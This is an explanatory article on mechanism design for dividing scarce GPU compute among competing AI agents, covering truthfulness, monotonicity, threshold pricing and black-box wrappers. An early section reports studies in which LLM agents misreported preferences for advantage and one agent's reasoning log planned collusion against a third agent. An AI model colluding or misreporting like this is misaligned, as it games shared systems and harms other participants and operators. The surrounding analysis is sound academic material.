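# Can a heuristic compute allocator be made truthful for AI agents without redesigning it? Monotonicity and the limits of black-box reductions

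## What is the developer trying to achieve, and what does "truthful" mean?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and computer science that studies how to write rules for self-interested participants who have private information. In an auction, for instance, the seller does not know what the lot is worth to each bidder, and a bidder may do better by hiding it. Algorithmic mechanism design also requires that a computer can work out the result in reasonable time.

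A developer has a limited supply of compute, either a pool of GPUs (the processors on which AI models train and run) or a fixed quota of calls to a model's API (the interface other software uses to access it). Many AI agents want a share, and their combined demand exceeds the supply. Each agent acts for a *principal*, the person or firm that sent it, and the principals are rivals. Every agent reports what a block of compute is worth to it, and a fast program, the *allocator*, uses the reports to divide the compute. If an agent is instructed to serve its principal, and a false report brings more compute or a smaller bill, there is little reason to expect a true report.

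Similar systems already exist. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a market at Google that divides several hundred thousand chips among the company's teams and clears about once a minute. Its designers assume that scarcity leads participants to behave strategically, even though they are colleagues. *Inference Auctions* (2026) proposes auctioning the capacity that serves language models at busy times. According to *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025), users of scarce resources such as GPUs can inflate their demand or hold it back to influence later allocations in their favour.

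The evidence on language-model agents is thinner. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents submitted rankings to a matching rule that is open to manipulation, and those that misreported got partners they preferred. Under a more complicated rule, agents that misreported often ended up worse off. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents competing for GPU hours with optional paid priority. One agent's reasoning log contains a plan to team up with a second and leave the third no cheap hours. This is collusion rather than misreporting, but an agent that can plan to collude can presumably also misreport.

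False reports are a practical problem for the developer. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* that when an allocator relies on false reports, exaggerated jobs displace more valuable ones.

### Why the allocator is only approximate

The textbook version of the developer's problem is the knapsack auction. Aggarwal and Hartline, in *Knapsack Auctions*, studied it with search-engine advertising in mind. Each bidder has one object of publicly known size and a private value for getting it into a knapsack of fixed capacity. Here, the knapsack is ten GPUs for one night, and the objects are jobs. Finding the set of jobs with the highest total value is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. A program can check all eight combinations of three jobs, but sixty jobs have more than a billion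 billion combinations, too many to check one by one.

Knapsack is one of the easier problems of this kind, since fast methods can get as close to the optimum as one likes. A real cluster must also handle several types of chip, several locations and jobs that arrive without warning. In the setting of Dehghan and colleagues, the provider must accept or reject each job on arrival, without knowing which jobs will come later.

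So developers use heuristics. Roth (2025), in *Approximation in Mechanism Design*, teaches a standard one, which ranks jobs by value per unit of size and admits them in that order until one does not fit. This can perform badly on its own. In Roth's example, a knapsack has capacity 10, one job has size 10 and value 10, and another has size 1 and value 1.1. The small job ranks first and leaves too little room for the large one, so the result is worth 1.1 instead of 10. To fix this, the program checks at the end whether the first job that did not fit is worth more than all the admitted jobs together. If it is, the program drops the admitted jobs and runs only the single most valuable job. The result is then always worth at least half the optimum.

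### The model, on three jobs

Suppose ten GPUs are free tonight and three agents each want to run one job.

| Job | GPUs needed (public) | True value in dollars (private) | Value per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 400 | 200 |
| B | 5 | 800 | 160 |
| C | 4 | 500 | 125 |

Any two of the jobs fit. All three need eleven GPUs and do not.

These are *single-parameter agents*, which means that each agent's only private information is one number, vᵢ. *On Black-Box Transformations in Downward-Closed Environments* (Suksompong, 2017) describes this number as the agent's value "per unit of stuff". The amount of stuff agent i gets is xᵢ, which here is 1 if the job runs and 0 if it does not. With API quota, xᵢ could be a number of calls. Treating the job sizes as public is a strong assumption. Dehghan and colleagues treat a job's duration and resource needs as private too, and an owner can misstate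 those as easily as the value.

Each agent submits a *report* bᵢ, which may differ from its true value vᵢ. A *mechanism* consists of the allocator, which turns the reports into an allocation, and a payment rule, which turns them into a charge pᵢ for each agent. An agent's *utility* is the value it receives minus what it pays, vᵢxᵢ − pᵢ. *Welfare* is the sum of vᵢxᵢ over all agents. It excludes payments because they only move money from the agents to the developer.

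If all three agents are honest, Roth's rule admits A, then B, and stops at C, for a welfare of 1,200. The best pair is B and C, worth 1,300, which is about 1.08 times as much. The *approximation ratio* is the largest such factor over all possible inputs, and for this rule it is at most 2. (Suksompong uses the inverse, a fraction no greater than 1.) A developer with a good idea of typical demand may care more about the average. Hartline and Lucier (2010), in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, also define an average version, which compares the allocator's expected welfare with the best expected welfare.

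Suppose for now that compute is free and C lies. It reports 900, or 225 per GPU, and moves to the top of the ranking. A comes next, and B no longer fits. C gains 500, but true welfare falls from 1,200 to 900 because C has displaced B, the most valuable of the three jobs.

Charging each winner the value it reported removes the incentive to exaggerate but creates an incentive to under-report. An honest B pays 800 for something worth 800 and gains nothing. If it reports 650 instead, it still ranks above C and runs, and it gains 150.

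A better price is 640, the amount C's report must exceed to rank above B. If the developer charges C that price whenever its job runs, C loses 140 by lying. Prices set this way make honesty the best choice for all three agents. Many heuristic allocators don't have such prices, and Myerson's theorem determines which ones do.

### What an agent must believe

A mechanism is *truthful* if an honest report is best for each agent whatever the others report. In symbols, for every agent i, every alternative report bᵢ and every list b₋ᵢ of the other agents' reports:

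vᵢxᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢxᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ)

Economists call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. It is attractive because what an agent should report doesn't depend on whether it thinks its rivals are honest, dishonest or broken. The agent only has to trust the developer to apply the published rule.

A mechanism that makes random choices can have a weaker property. It is *truthful in expectation* if an honest report gives each agent the highest average payoff over those choices, whatever the others report. In a lottery for a single slot, for example, a report of b dollars, up to 1,000, might win with probability b/1,000 and incur a fee of b²/2,000, win or lose. If C's job is worth $500, an honest report wins half the time, for an average value of $250, and the $125 fee leaves $125. A report of $600 leaves 300 − 180 = $120, and a report of $400 leaves 200 − 80 = $120.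 Honesty gives C the highest average payoff, but if C could foresee a losing draw, it would report zero to avoid the fee. The agent therefore has to believe that nobody can predict the draw, and it has to care about its average payoff and not about risk.

*On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) contrasts truthfulness in expectation with *universal truthfulness*, under which honesty remains best even for an agent that knows the mechanism's random choices in advance. The weaker notion allows better performance. For auctions of many identical items, which model API quota fairly well, the paper gives a mechanism that is truthful in expectation and gets arbitrarily close to the best welfare in reasonable time. For a close variant of that problem, it proves that a universally truthful mechanism cannot guarantee more than half the best welfare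 without an exponential amount of communication. Critics had objected that truthfulness in expectation assumes agents are neutral to risk, when real agents dislike it. *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (2012) largely answers this objection by showing that any mechanism that is truthful in expectation can be modified to remove the assumption while keeping its allocation rule.

*Bayesian truthful* is weaker in a different way. An honest report is best on average over the other agents' values, provided the others are honest too. The average is taken over a *prior*, the probability distribution from which the agents' values come, and Hartline and Lucier assume that the agents and the designer all know it. Suppose B's report is low or high with equal probability. If C reports 500, its job runs only when B's report is low; if C reports 700, its job runs only when B's report is high.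 Either way, C pays 300 if the job runs. Averaged over B's reports, C's job has a one-half chance of running with either report, so C has no reason to claim 700. But if C learns that B's report is high, it does have a reason, because its job will run only if it claims 700. An agent in a Bayesian truthful mechanism therefore needs to believe that the prior is right, that its rivals are honest, and that it has no inside information about them, which is a lot to assume when agents meet in the same market every minute.

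### What a wrapper may do

*The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos, 2019) gives an example of why a developer might want to leave the allocator alone. A small cloud platform serves one large client, who buys several types of virtual machine, some heavy on memory and others on processing. The client's value for each type is private. The platform can map virtual machines onto physical hardware in many ways, so whether an order is feasible depends on internal technology that the pricing team cannot see. An engineering team has supplied an algorithm that takes the client's values and proposes an allocation, but it has no guarantee about incentives. The pricing team has to build a truthful mechanism around the algorithm while preserving the algorithm's expected welfare.

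This client has one private number per machine type, so it is not a single-parameter agent. A general method, if one existed, would still let engineers improve the packing and economists look after the incentives, without either group needing to understand the other's work.

A *wrapper* is a method that can only run the allocator on chosen inputs and must build a truthful mechanism from the outputs. The literature calls it a black-box reduction or black-box transformation. A wrapper may give the allocator any list of reports, including lists that nobody submitted, and observe the resulting allocation. In Bayesian versions, it may also draw samples from the prior. It may not read the allocator's code. It also gets no description of the feasibility constraints, a condition that Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier (2011) state in *On the Impossibility of Black-Box Transformations in Mechanism Design*.

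In return, it must produce feasible allocations, achieve the chosen kind of truthfulness, and keep welfare close to the allocator's. Papers differ on how close. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (2017) allows each agent's expected welfare to drop by at most a small amount ε, and requires a running time polynomial in the number of agents and 1/ε.

Without access to the constraints, a wrapper can generally be sure that an allocation is feasible only if the allocator has already returned it. In the three-job example, if the allocator has returned A and B together, the wrapper cannot infer that B and C would also fit. If the problem is known to be *downward-closed*, meaning that taking resources away from any agent always leaves a feasible allocation, the wrapper can at least infer that A could run alone.

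The limit on running time matters just as much. With unlimited runs the task would be trivial, because the developer could try the allocator on every possible list of reports, collect all the allocations, and pick the best one for the reports that actually arrive. Gergatsouli and colleagues mention this method only to dismiss it. With thirty agents and ten possible reports each, there would be 10³⁰ lists to try.

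In slides for the same work, Gergatsouli and colleagues separate two questions. The first is whether the developer can leave the allocator unchanged and only add payments. This works for Roth's rule, but for other heuristics no payment rule works, and the developer needs a modified allocation with matching payments. The second is whether a wrapper can produce that modified allocation from outside, which depends largely on what the developer knows about demand. When the prior is known, Hartline and Lucier's general method achieves Bayesian truthfulness for single-parameter agents. Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier proved that without a prior, no wrapper can make every allocator truthful and still preserve its worst-case guarantee.

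## Which allocators can be made truthful by prices alone, and how are the prices found?

Prices alone can make an allocator truthful only if it is *monotone*, meaning that an agent never receives less when it raises its report and the others keep theirs fixed. For single-parameter agents, monotonicity is also sufficient. Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) proved a version of this for a seller with one object. Archer and Tardos's *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* (2001) extended it to any problem in which an agent's value is its private number times the amount it gets. The 2001 paper uses costs instead of values because its agents are machines that are paid to do work. An agent that reports a higher cost must therefore never get more work, but the mathematics is otherwise the same.

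The theorem also supplies the prices. Fix the other agents' reports and write x(v) for the amount an agent gets when it reports v. The truthful payment is

p(v) = v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz

plus a constant, which may depend on the other agents' reports but not on the agent's own. Designers usually set the constant to zero, so that an agent that gets nothing pays nothing. An honest agent then keeps exactly the integral, which is never negative, so it cannot lose by taking part.

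Suppose an agent values GPU time at $6 per hour. Given its rivals' reports, the allocator gives it nothing if it reports less than $2 per hour, 4 hours if it reports between $2 and $5, and 10 hours if it reports more than $5. If it truthfully reports $6, it gets 10 hours, which are worth $60 to it. The integral is the area under the allocation curve up to $6, which is 4 hours × $3 plus 10 hours × $1, or $22. The agent therefore pays $60 − $22 = $38, for a net gain of $22.

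An easier way to calculate the $38 is to charge each hour at the lowest report that would have secured it. Four hours at $2 and six hours at $5 come to $8 + $30. Brown University's lecture notes *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) present this payment as the area to the left of the allocation curve.

If the agent reports $3 instead, it gets 4 hours for $8 and keeps $24 − $8 = $16, which is $6 less than it keeps by reporting truthfully. An agent also does worse by reporting too high a value. If its true value is $4 per hour, it keeps $8 by reporting truthfully. If it reports $6, it pays $38 for hours that are worth $40 to it and keeps $2.

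### Why monotonicity is necessary

Take two possible values for the same agent, s and t, with s less than t. If the mechanism is truthful, an agent with value t must not gain by reporting s, and an agent with value s must not gain by reporting t:

t·x(t) − p(t) ≥ t·x(s) − p(s)

s·x(s) − p(s) ≥ s·x(t) − p(t)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves (t − s)·(x(t) − x(s)) ≥ 0. Since t is larger than s, x(t) cannot be smaller than x(s). This holds for any payments, so no pricing scheme can make an allocator truthful if it violates this condition.

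Some allocators cannot be made truthful by any prices. Suppose an allocator gives an agent 10 hours if it reports a value of $3 per hour, but only 4 hours if it reports $6. If the agent's true value is $6, the extra six hours are worth $36 to it, so the developer must charge at least $36 more for the low report than for the high one to stop it from reporting $3. If its true value is $3, the six hours are worth only $18, so a surcharge above $18 would lead it to report $6. No surcharge can be both at least $36 and at most $18.

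### Why monotonicity is enough

Now suppose the allocator is monotone and the developer charges p. An agent with true value v considers reporting a higher number, w. Substituting the formula into its utility shows that the lie costs it

(w − v)·x(w) − ∫ᵥʷ x(z) dz

The first term is the area of a rectangle with base from v to w and height x(w), the allocation at w. The second is the area under the allocation curve from v to w. Because the curve never falls, it stays at or below x(w) on this interval, so the area under it fits inside the rectangle and the difference cannot be negative.

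If w is lower than v, the agent's loss from reporting w is the area under the curve from w to v, minus the area of a rectangle with the same width and height x(w). The loss is never negative, because the curve is never below the top of the rectangle. In the example, the area under the curve from 3 to 6 is 4 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 18 and the rectangle's area is 3 × 4 = 12, so the agent loses $6 by reporting $3.

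### How much freedom is left in the prices

Very little. Rearranging the two incentive inequalities gives bounds on how much more the agent pays at t than at s:

s·(x(t) − x(s)) ≤ p(t) − p(s) ≤ t·(x(t) − x(s))

The price cannot change where the allocation is flat. Suppose the allocation jumps from 4 hours to 10 at a report of $5. If we take s just below 5 and t just above, both bounds approach $30, so the six extra hours must cost $30. This determines the prices except for the starting constant, which can be chosen freely.

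The general proof of this took longer than the literature suggests. Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of incentive compatible single-parameter mechanisms revisited*, point out that Archer and Tardos derived the formula by calculus for smooth curves and then wrongly asserted that the same reasoning covers all the others. A step curve has zero slope everywhere except at the jumps, where its slope is undefined, so the calculus version of the formula gives a price of zero. This case matters to developers because compute allocators nearly always produce steps. Apt and Heering instead compare any two truthful price rules for the same allocator. They show that the difference between the rules never jumps and stays flat wherever the allocation curve is continuous. If the curve has finitely many steps in any interval, the difference must therefore be a constant. More advanced results extend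 this to every monotone curve, so the theorem still holds.

The prices are unique only if agents can report any number. If agents may only report whole dollars, and a job loses at $625 and wins at $626, any price from $625 to $626 works. Milionis and Pires (2026) note in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* that discrete reports allow infinitely many valid price rules. The range of valid prices is only as wide as the step between permitted reports.

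A developer can therefore raise revenue only by adjusting the constant in the prices or by changing who gets what.

### What monotonicity does not require

The monotonicity test concerns only how an agent's allocation changes with its own report. Milionis and Pires give an example with two agents, each of which can report low or high. If both report low, both get the good, and if both report high, neither does. If only one reports high, that agent gets it and the other doesn't. Each agent's allocation depends only on its rival's report, so raising its own report never loses it the good. The allocator is therefore monotone, and a price of zero makes it truthful, but it is terrible for welfare. Monotonicity tests only incentives, so a monotone allocator can still waste the whole cluster.

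The same theorem covers the weaker kinds of truthfulness if x(v) is an average. Averaging over the allocator's own random choices gives the condition for truthfulness in expectation. Averaging over the rivals' values as well gives the condition for Bayesian truthfulness. Myerson's original lemma is this Bayesian version, in which a bidder's overall chance of winning must not fall as its value rises. The Bayesian condition is easier to meet, because an allocation that falls as the bidder's value rises against some rivals may still rise on average. Repairs that rely on a known prior, such as ironing, are designed to meet only this condition.

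The theorem also assumes that ten hours are worth ten times as much as one, which is often false for compute. Andelman and Mansour, in *A Sufficient Condition for Truthfulness with Single Parameter Agents*, relax this by letting value depend on the outcome and the private number in more complicated ways. Roughly, their condition is that a higher report must lead to an outcome whose value rises at least as fast with the private number as the value of the outcome from a lower report. If an agent with private number t values h hours at t·√h, that value rises with t at the rate √h, so the condition is again that hours never fall as the report rises. The price formula stays the same with √h in place of h, but the developer has to know the shape of the curve. If agents differ in how quickly extra hours lose their value, and that is private as well, they are no longer single-parameter agents.

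### Prices for jobs that run or don't

When a job either runs or doesn't, its allocation curve has a single step at T, the lowest report with which the job wins when the other reports are held fixed. The area under the curve up to a winning report v is v − T, so the winner pays v − (v − T) = T. A loser pays nothing.

When the three jobs compete for ten GPUs, Roth's rule ranks them by value per GPU, and A and B win. B needs five GPUs and has to beat C's $125 per GPU, so it wins with any report above $625 and pays that amount. B is worth $800, so it keeps $175. A needs two GPUs and would lose to C if it reported less than $250, so it pays $250 and keeps $150. Neither can lower its own price, because the price depends only on what the others reported.

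A wrapper can find these prices without information about how the allocator ranks jobs. It holds the other reports fixed and does a binary search on the winner's report. B wins at 800, so the wrapper tries 400 and B loses, then 600 and B loses, then 700 and B wins. Each run halves the range, and about ten runs locate the price to the nearest dollar. *An Approximate Truthful Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions with Single Parameter Agents* (Archer, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) uses a search of this kind to compute threshold prices. The method depends on monotonicity. If B could win at 400, lose at 600 and win again at 700, the search might stop at any of several boundaries, and none would be the right price.

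### Estimating prices by random sampling

Binary search works because there is only one step to find. An allocator may produce many steps if it hands out varying amounts of hours or API calls, or if it gives each agent a probability of winning. Archer and colleagues had a probability curve with possibly exponentially many steps, so they could not compute the integral exactly in reasonable time.

They estimate it instead. The area under the curve from 0 to the report b equals b times the curve's average height, and the height at a random point is an unbiased estimate of the average height. So the wrapper draws a number u uniformly between 0 and b, runs the allocator again as if the agent had reported u, and notes the amount x(u). For an allocator that makes no random choices of its own, it charges

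b·x(b) − b·x(u)

In the GPU-hours example, b is 6 and b·x(b) is $60. One time in three, u falls below 2, x(u) is zero, and the agent pays the full $60. Half the time, u falls between 2 and 5 and the agent pays $60 − $24 = $36. One time in six, u is above 5 and the agent pays nothing. The average payment is $20 + $18 + $0 = $38, which is the required amount.

With n agents, this takes n + 1 runs, one for the allocation and one for each agent's payment. The resulting mechanism is truthful only in expectation.

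When winning depends partly on chance, Archer and colleagues charge only the winners, so they have to multiply each winner's refund by an estimate of one divided by that winner's chance of winning. The scaled refund can exceed the agent's whole report, which makes the payment negative, so the auctioneer pays the buyer. They concede in a footnote that this happens often.

### Getting by with one run

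Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, reduced the n + 1 runs to one. The allocator has to be monotone, and the developer picks a small probability μ. For agents with positive values, the method has three steps:

1. For each agent separately, keep its report b with probability 1 − μ. Otherwise replace b with the lower number b·γ^(1/(1−μ)), where γ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
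2. Run the allocator once on the modified reports and carry out the allocation it returns.
3. Charge each agent its original report times the amount it received. If step 1 lowered its report, also pay it a rebate of 1/μ times that charge.

With μ = 0.1, the agent that values GPU hours at $6 faces the following lottery, supposing that its rivals' reports stay unchanged:

| The agent's report | Probability | Hours received | Payment | Agent's gain |
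|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept at $6 | 90% | 10 | $60 | $0 |
| lowered, but still above $5 | 1.5% | 10 | −$540 | $600 |
| lowered to between $2 and $5 | 4.8% | 4 | −$216 | $240 |
| lowered to below $2 | 3.7% | 0 | $0 | $0 |

On average, the agent gets 9.34 hours, pays $35.53 and keeps about $20.52. These figures differ slightly from 10 hours, $38 and $22 because the method sometimes runs the allocator on a lowered report, which changes the allocation.

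It is not obvious that the expected payment is right, because randomly lowering reports changes the allocation curve that the payment must match. Suppose the mechanism instead lowered the report, with probability μ, to a number drawn uniformly between 0 and b, and based the rebate on what the agent then gets. This would estimate the area under the original allocator's curve, but the agents face an allocator that sometimes lowers their reports, and its curve is different. Changing the sampling to match the new curve would change the allocation again, so the estimate would still be for the wrong curve.

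Babaioff and colleagues avoid this loop with a recursive draw. With probability μ, the procedure picks b′ uniformly between 0 and b, then treats b′ as if the agent had reported it. It keeps b′ with probability 1 − μ, and otherwise picks a lower number and repeats. The expression b·γ^(1/(1−μ)) in step 1 produces the same distribution in a single draw.

X(u) is the average amount that an agent reporting u gets under the whole procedure, including the resampling. If the first draw is b′ = u, everything afterwards happens as it would for an agent that reported u, so the agent gets X(u) on average. Since b′ is uniform between 0 and b, the average over all draws is the area under X from 0 to b, divided by b. With probability μ, the agent gets a rebate of b/μ times the amount received, so both μ and b cancel and the expected rebate is exactly the area under X. The charge before the rebate averages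 b·X(b), so the expected payment is b·X(b) minus that area, which is Myerson's formula for the allocator that the agents actually face. That allocator is monotone because, for any given random draw, a higher original report leads to a higher modified one.

### What the single run costs

The main drawback, as the table shows, is that nine times out of ten the honest agent pays the full value of what it gets and gains nothing. Its whole reward for honesty comes from rare, large rebates. It never loses money, but an agent that judged the rule by a few dozen rounds might see few rebates and conclude that it should report less.

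Making μ smaller keeps the allocation closer to the original and makes the rebates rarer and larger. At μ = 0.01, the largest net payout in the example rises from $540 to $5,940. The developer bears this risk too, and its revenue in a single round can be negative. Babaioff and colleagues argue that the risk shrinks for someone who runs many independent auctions. A market that clears every minute would run many auctions, but not all of them would be independent.

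When μ is small, the modification only slightly weakens an allocator's worst-case welfare guarantee, but an allocator without such a guarantee can lose much more. If the original allocator always achieves at least half of the best possible welfare, the modified one achieves, on average, at least ½ × (1 − μ/(2 − μ)) of it. At μ = 0.1 that is about 47%, however many agents there are. *Single-Call Mechanisms* (Wilkens and Sivan, 2010) describes an allocator with no worst-case guarantee, which serves everybody if all reports reach certain levels and nobody otherwise. A single lowered report can wipe out its entire welfare, so its expected welfare depends on the chance that every report survives unchanged. That chance falls as the number of agents grows, and with thirty agents and μ = 0.01 it is about 74%.

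Wilkens and Sivan proved that no general-purpose single-run method can avoid large rebates in the worst case. A truthful price depends on what the agent would have received with lower reports, and a method that runs the allocator only once can learn this only by sometimes lowering the report. The less often it does so, the larger the rebate must be when it does. Among methods that work for every monotone allocator and preserve a given share of welfare, above about 37%, the method of Babaioff and colleagues has the smallest worst-case payment and the smallest variance, both measured relative to the agents' reported values. The same holds if the developer wants to preserve revenue, or the probability of leaving all the reports unchanged. A method built for one particular allocator might still do better.

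A developer who can run the allocator twice has an easier option. Babaioff and colleagues credit the economist Ilya Segal with observing that two runs are enough for any truthful single-parameter mechanism. The first run uses the original reports and settles the allocation. The second samples a payment for one randomly chosen agent, and the developer scales that payment up to account for the agents not sampled. This leaves the allocation unchanged, but the payments still vary a lot.

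Babaioff and colleagues also extend the single-run method to agents with several private numbers, such as a client with a separate value for each type of virtual machine. The allocator must then satisfy a stronger condition called *cycle monotonicity*, which they describe as very restrictive.

### When the scheduler cannot replay the past

If an allocator takes a second to run, a developer with spare machines can easily run it n + 1 times. In other settings a second run is impossible, because the result depends on events that happen only once.

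Babaioff and colleagues developed their method for online advertising. A website shows one ad per visitor and learns from the clicks which ads are popular. To price an advertiser's clicks, the site has to know how many the advertiser would have received with a lower report. But with a lower report, the site would have shown some visitors different ads and learned from those clicks instead, and it can't go back and do that. Earlier work had proved that, because of this, deterministic truthful mechanisms have *regret* that grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) over T visitors. Regret is the welfare lost compared with always showing the best ad. The single-run method reduces it to about T^(1/2), which is the best possible rate even when every advertiser reports truthfully. Leaving constants aside, regret after a million visitors is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

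A compute scheduler can have the same problem. A job's real running time may become known only when it finishes, and whether it runs tonight can change which jobs arrive or fit tomorrow. Wilkens and Sivan discuss cloud services in which machine owners report a cost per unit of time and the scheduler estimates how long each job will take. They show, with an advertising example, that rerunning the scheduler on estimates can break truthfulness even if the estimates lead to the right allocation.

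The same thing can happen with two nodes. A fast node completes 10 tasks an hour and a slow one completes 9. Agent A values a completed task at $10, and agent B at $9. The best allocation gives A the fast node. Suppose the developer correctly estimates the fast node's speed but thinks the slow one completes only 5 tasks an hour. The allocator still gives A the fast node, but it overestimates how much this costs B, so it charges A $4.50 per task instead of the correct 90 cents. A keeps $55 an hour. If A pretended to value tasks less than B does, it could have the slow node for free and keep $90 an hour.

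The single-run method avoids this error because its payments use only the amounts that agents actually received, which the developer can measure afterwards. The estimates still affect the allocation, so the allocator has to remain monotone despite their errors. Wilkens and Sivan show that it does in the advertising case, as long as the estimates rank the slots correctly.

### Can a developer check for monotonicity by running the allocator?

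All these pricing methods assume that the allocator is monotone. If it isn't, a wrapper will still produce prices, but they won't make the allocator truthful. So the developer would like to test for monotonicity first, and Milionis and Pires have worked out how many runs that takes.

Their test repeatedly picks an agent and a list of rival reports at random, runs the allocator with two different reports from that agent, and checks whether the higher report brought the agent less compute. A monotone allocator always passes. The test catches, with high probability, any allocator that is *ε-far* from monotone, meaning that the developer would have to change its output on at least a fraction ε of all possible lists of reports to make it monotone. With n agents, the number of runs is roughly n/ε, times a factor that grows slowly with the number of permitted reports. For thirty agents and ε of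 1%, n/ε is 3,000. Milionis and Pires also prove that no test can do much better, even if it chooses each run based on earlier results.

That is practical, but it leaves room for violations. The fraction ε counts every possible list of reports equally, while real reports may cluster in a region where the allocator is not monotone. An agent that finds such a region can exploit it every time the market clears. Ruling out all violations takes a number of runs that grows as 2ⁿ, about a billion for thirty agents with only two possible reports each. Running an allocator can therefore show that it is not monotone, but with more than a few agents, only a proof based on how it works can show that it is monotone everywhere.

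## Why do heuristic allocators fail the test, and why do VCG payments not rescue them?

Even an allocator built entirely from sensible parts can violate monotonicity by dropping an agent because the agent raised its report.

Suppose a cluster has 10 free GPU-hours and two agents that each want to run a job. Agent A's job needs all 10 hours, so the cluster can run only one of the two. Agent B's job needs one hour and is worth $2, which B reports truthfully.

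The allocator first tries an exact method, building a table with one row for every cent of total reported value. Each row records the fewest GPU-hours that could produce that value, and the highest row that needs no more than 10 hours gives the best plan. Higher reports make the table longer, so the developer has capped it at $12. If the reports add up to more than that, the allocator skips the table and serves jobs in order of reported value per hour, passing over any that don't fit. The $12 cap is small to keep the example simple, but a cap of $12 million would cause the same problem.

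| A's report | Method | Job that runs |
|---|---|---|
| below $2 | exact | B |
| above $2 and up to $10 | exact | A |
| above $10 and below $20 | value per hour (A offers less than B's $2) | B |
| above $20 | value per hour (A offers more than B's $2) | A |

A report of $9 wins the whole cluster, and a report of $15 wins nothing.

No prices can fix this, and the same is true of any allocator that is not monotone. A would have to pay more when it wins by bidding $9 than when it loses by bidding $15. That difference must be at most $9, or A won't bid truthfully when its job is worth $9, but it must also be at least $15, or A will bid $9 when its job is worth $15.

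Pricing by binary search would charge A $2 if it wins with a report of up to $10, and $20 if it wins with a report above $20. If A's job is worth $25, A keeps $5 by reporting honestly and $23 by reporting $9.

### Where the dips come from

In this example, the fallback breaks monotonicity. Each method is monotone on its own, but A's report also determines which method the allocator uses. *Truthful Approximation Mechanisms for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions* (Mu'alem and Nisan, 2002) gives a simpler case, in which the highest report wins if the sum of all reports is even, and agent 1 wins if it is odd. If an agent other than agent 1 is winning, raising its report by one makes the sum odd, so it loses.

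They also work out when a switch between two monotone methods is safe. An agent that is winning under the first method must never trigger the switch to the second by raising its report, and an agent that is losing under the first must never trigger it by lowering its report. The cap on the table breaks the first condition, because A wins at $9 and triggers the switch by raising its report to $15.

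Limits on search time cause dips that are harder to predict. Many schedulers use branch-and-bound, which explores a tree of partial decisions ("run job 2, leave out job 3") and discards branches that cannot lead to a good enough plan. If the search runs to the end, it finds the optimum and is monotone. To save time, developers often stop it once it has a plan provably worth, say, 95% of the optimum. Lai and Parkes (2012), in *Monotone Branch-and-Bound Search for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions*, explain why this breaks monotonicity. Several plans may reach 95%, and a higher report can change the order in which the search makes its decisions. The search may then stop at a different one of these plans, which leaves the agent out. Lai and Parkes plotted results for selected agents in auctions with 1,000 agents and 100 items, and the curves show agents winning, losing and winning again as their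 reports rose.

Rounding is another source. The standard fast approximation for knapsack problems shortens the table by rounding every report down to a multiple of some unit. It makes the unit a fixed fraction of the largest report, so the agent with the largest report affects how the program rounds everyone else's. Here is a coarse version with ten GPUs, in which the unit is a quarter of the largest report:

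| Job | GPUs | Report | Units if P reports $8 (unit $2) | Units if P reports $9 (unit $2.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | $8 or $9 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | $2 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 2 | $2 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 5 | $7 | 3 | 3 |
| T | 5 | $5 | 2 | 2 |

If P reports $8, then P, Q and R together count for six units and beat S and T, which count for five. If P raises its report to $9, the small jobs Q and R round down to zero, so P's group counts for only four units and loses to S and T.

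Briest, Krysta and Vöcking (2011), in *Approximation Techniques for Utilitarian Mechanism Design*, observe that most known approximation techniques lack the monotonicity that truthfulness requires, and they build a monotone replacement for this technique. According to *Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial Allocation of Electric Power* (2015), the replacement repeats the calculation with a series of units that don't depend on the reports and keeps the best plan.

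Local search improves a plan by small changes until no change helps, and the final plan depends on which changes it makes along the way. Suppose it can either add A's job or add a different job. When A reports $2, adding A's job gives a plan worth $5 and adding the other job gives one worth $6. The search adds the other job, then adds A's job too, and stops. When A reports $4, adding A's job first gives a plan worth $7, so the search does that instead. Its best next step may then be to swap A's job for one worth $20, which leaves A's job out of the final plan.

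Running two monotone programs and keeping the better plan can still break monotonicity. Suppose the first program gives the cluster to a certain agent whenever it reports at least $10, and the second does so only when it reports at least $24. Below $24, the second program runs another job instead, worth $1 if the agent reports less than $12 and $100 otherwise. If the agent reports $11, the first program's plan is better and the agent wins. If it raises its report to $15, the second program's plan is worth $100 and the agent loses.

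The second program causes this because its plan improves as the agent's report rises, even though the plan gives the agent nothing. Mu'alem and Nisan prove that keeping the better plan preserves monotonicity if both programs are monotone and, in each, raising an agent's report never increases the plan's total value while the agent is losing and never reduces it while the agent is winning. Ranking jobs by value and ranking them by value per GPU both meet these conditions, so running both and keeping the better plan is monotone. It also always achieves at least half the best possible welfare.

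That result relies on public job sizes. In an example adapted from Mu'alem and Nisan, four agents compete for five machines. The first agent has a $6 job that needs machine 1. The others have a $5 job that needs machines 2 and 3, a $7 job that needs machines 3 to 5, and a $12 job that needs all five. The allocator makes one plan by ranking jobs by value and another by ranking them by value per machine, then picks the plan worth more. The first plan runs the $12 job and the second runs the $6 and $5 jobs, so the allocator picks the first. But if the first agent claims to need machine 2 as well, its job blocks the $5 job, and the second plan runs the $6 and $7 jobs instead. That plan is worth $13, so the first agent wins by asking for a machine it doesn't need.

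### Why plain ranking is monotone

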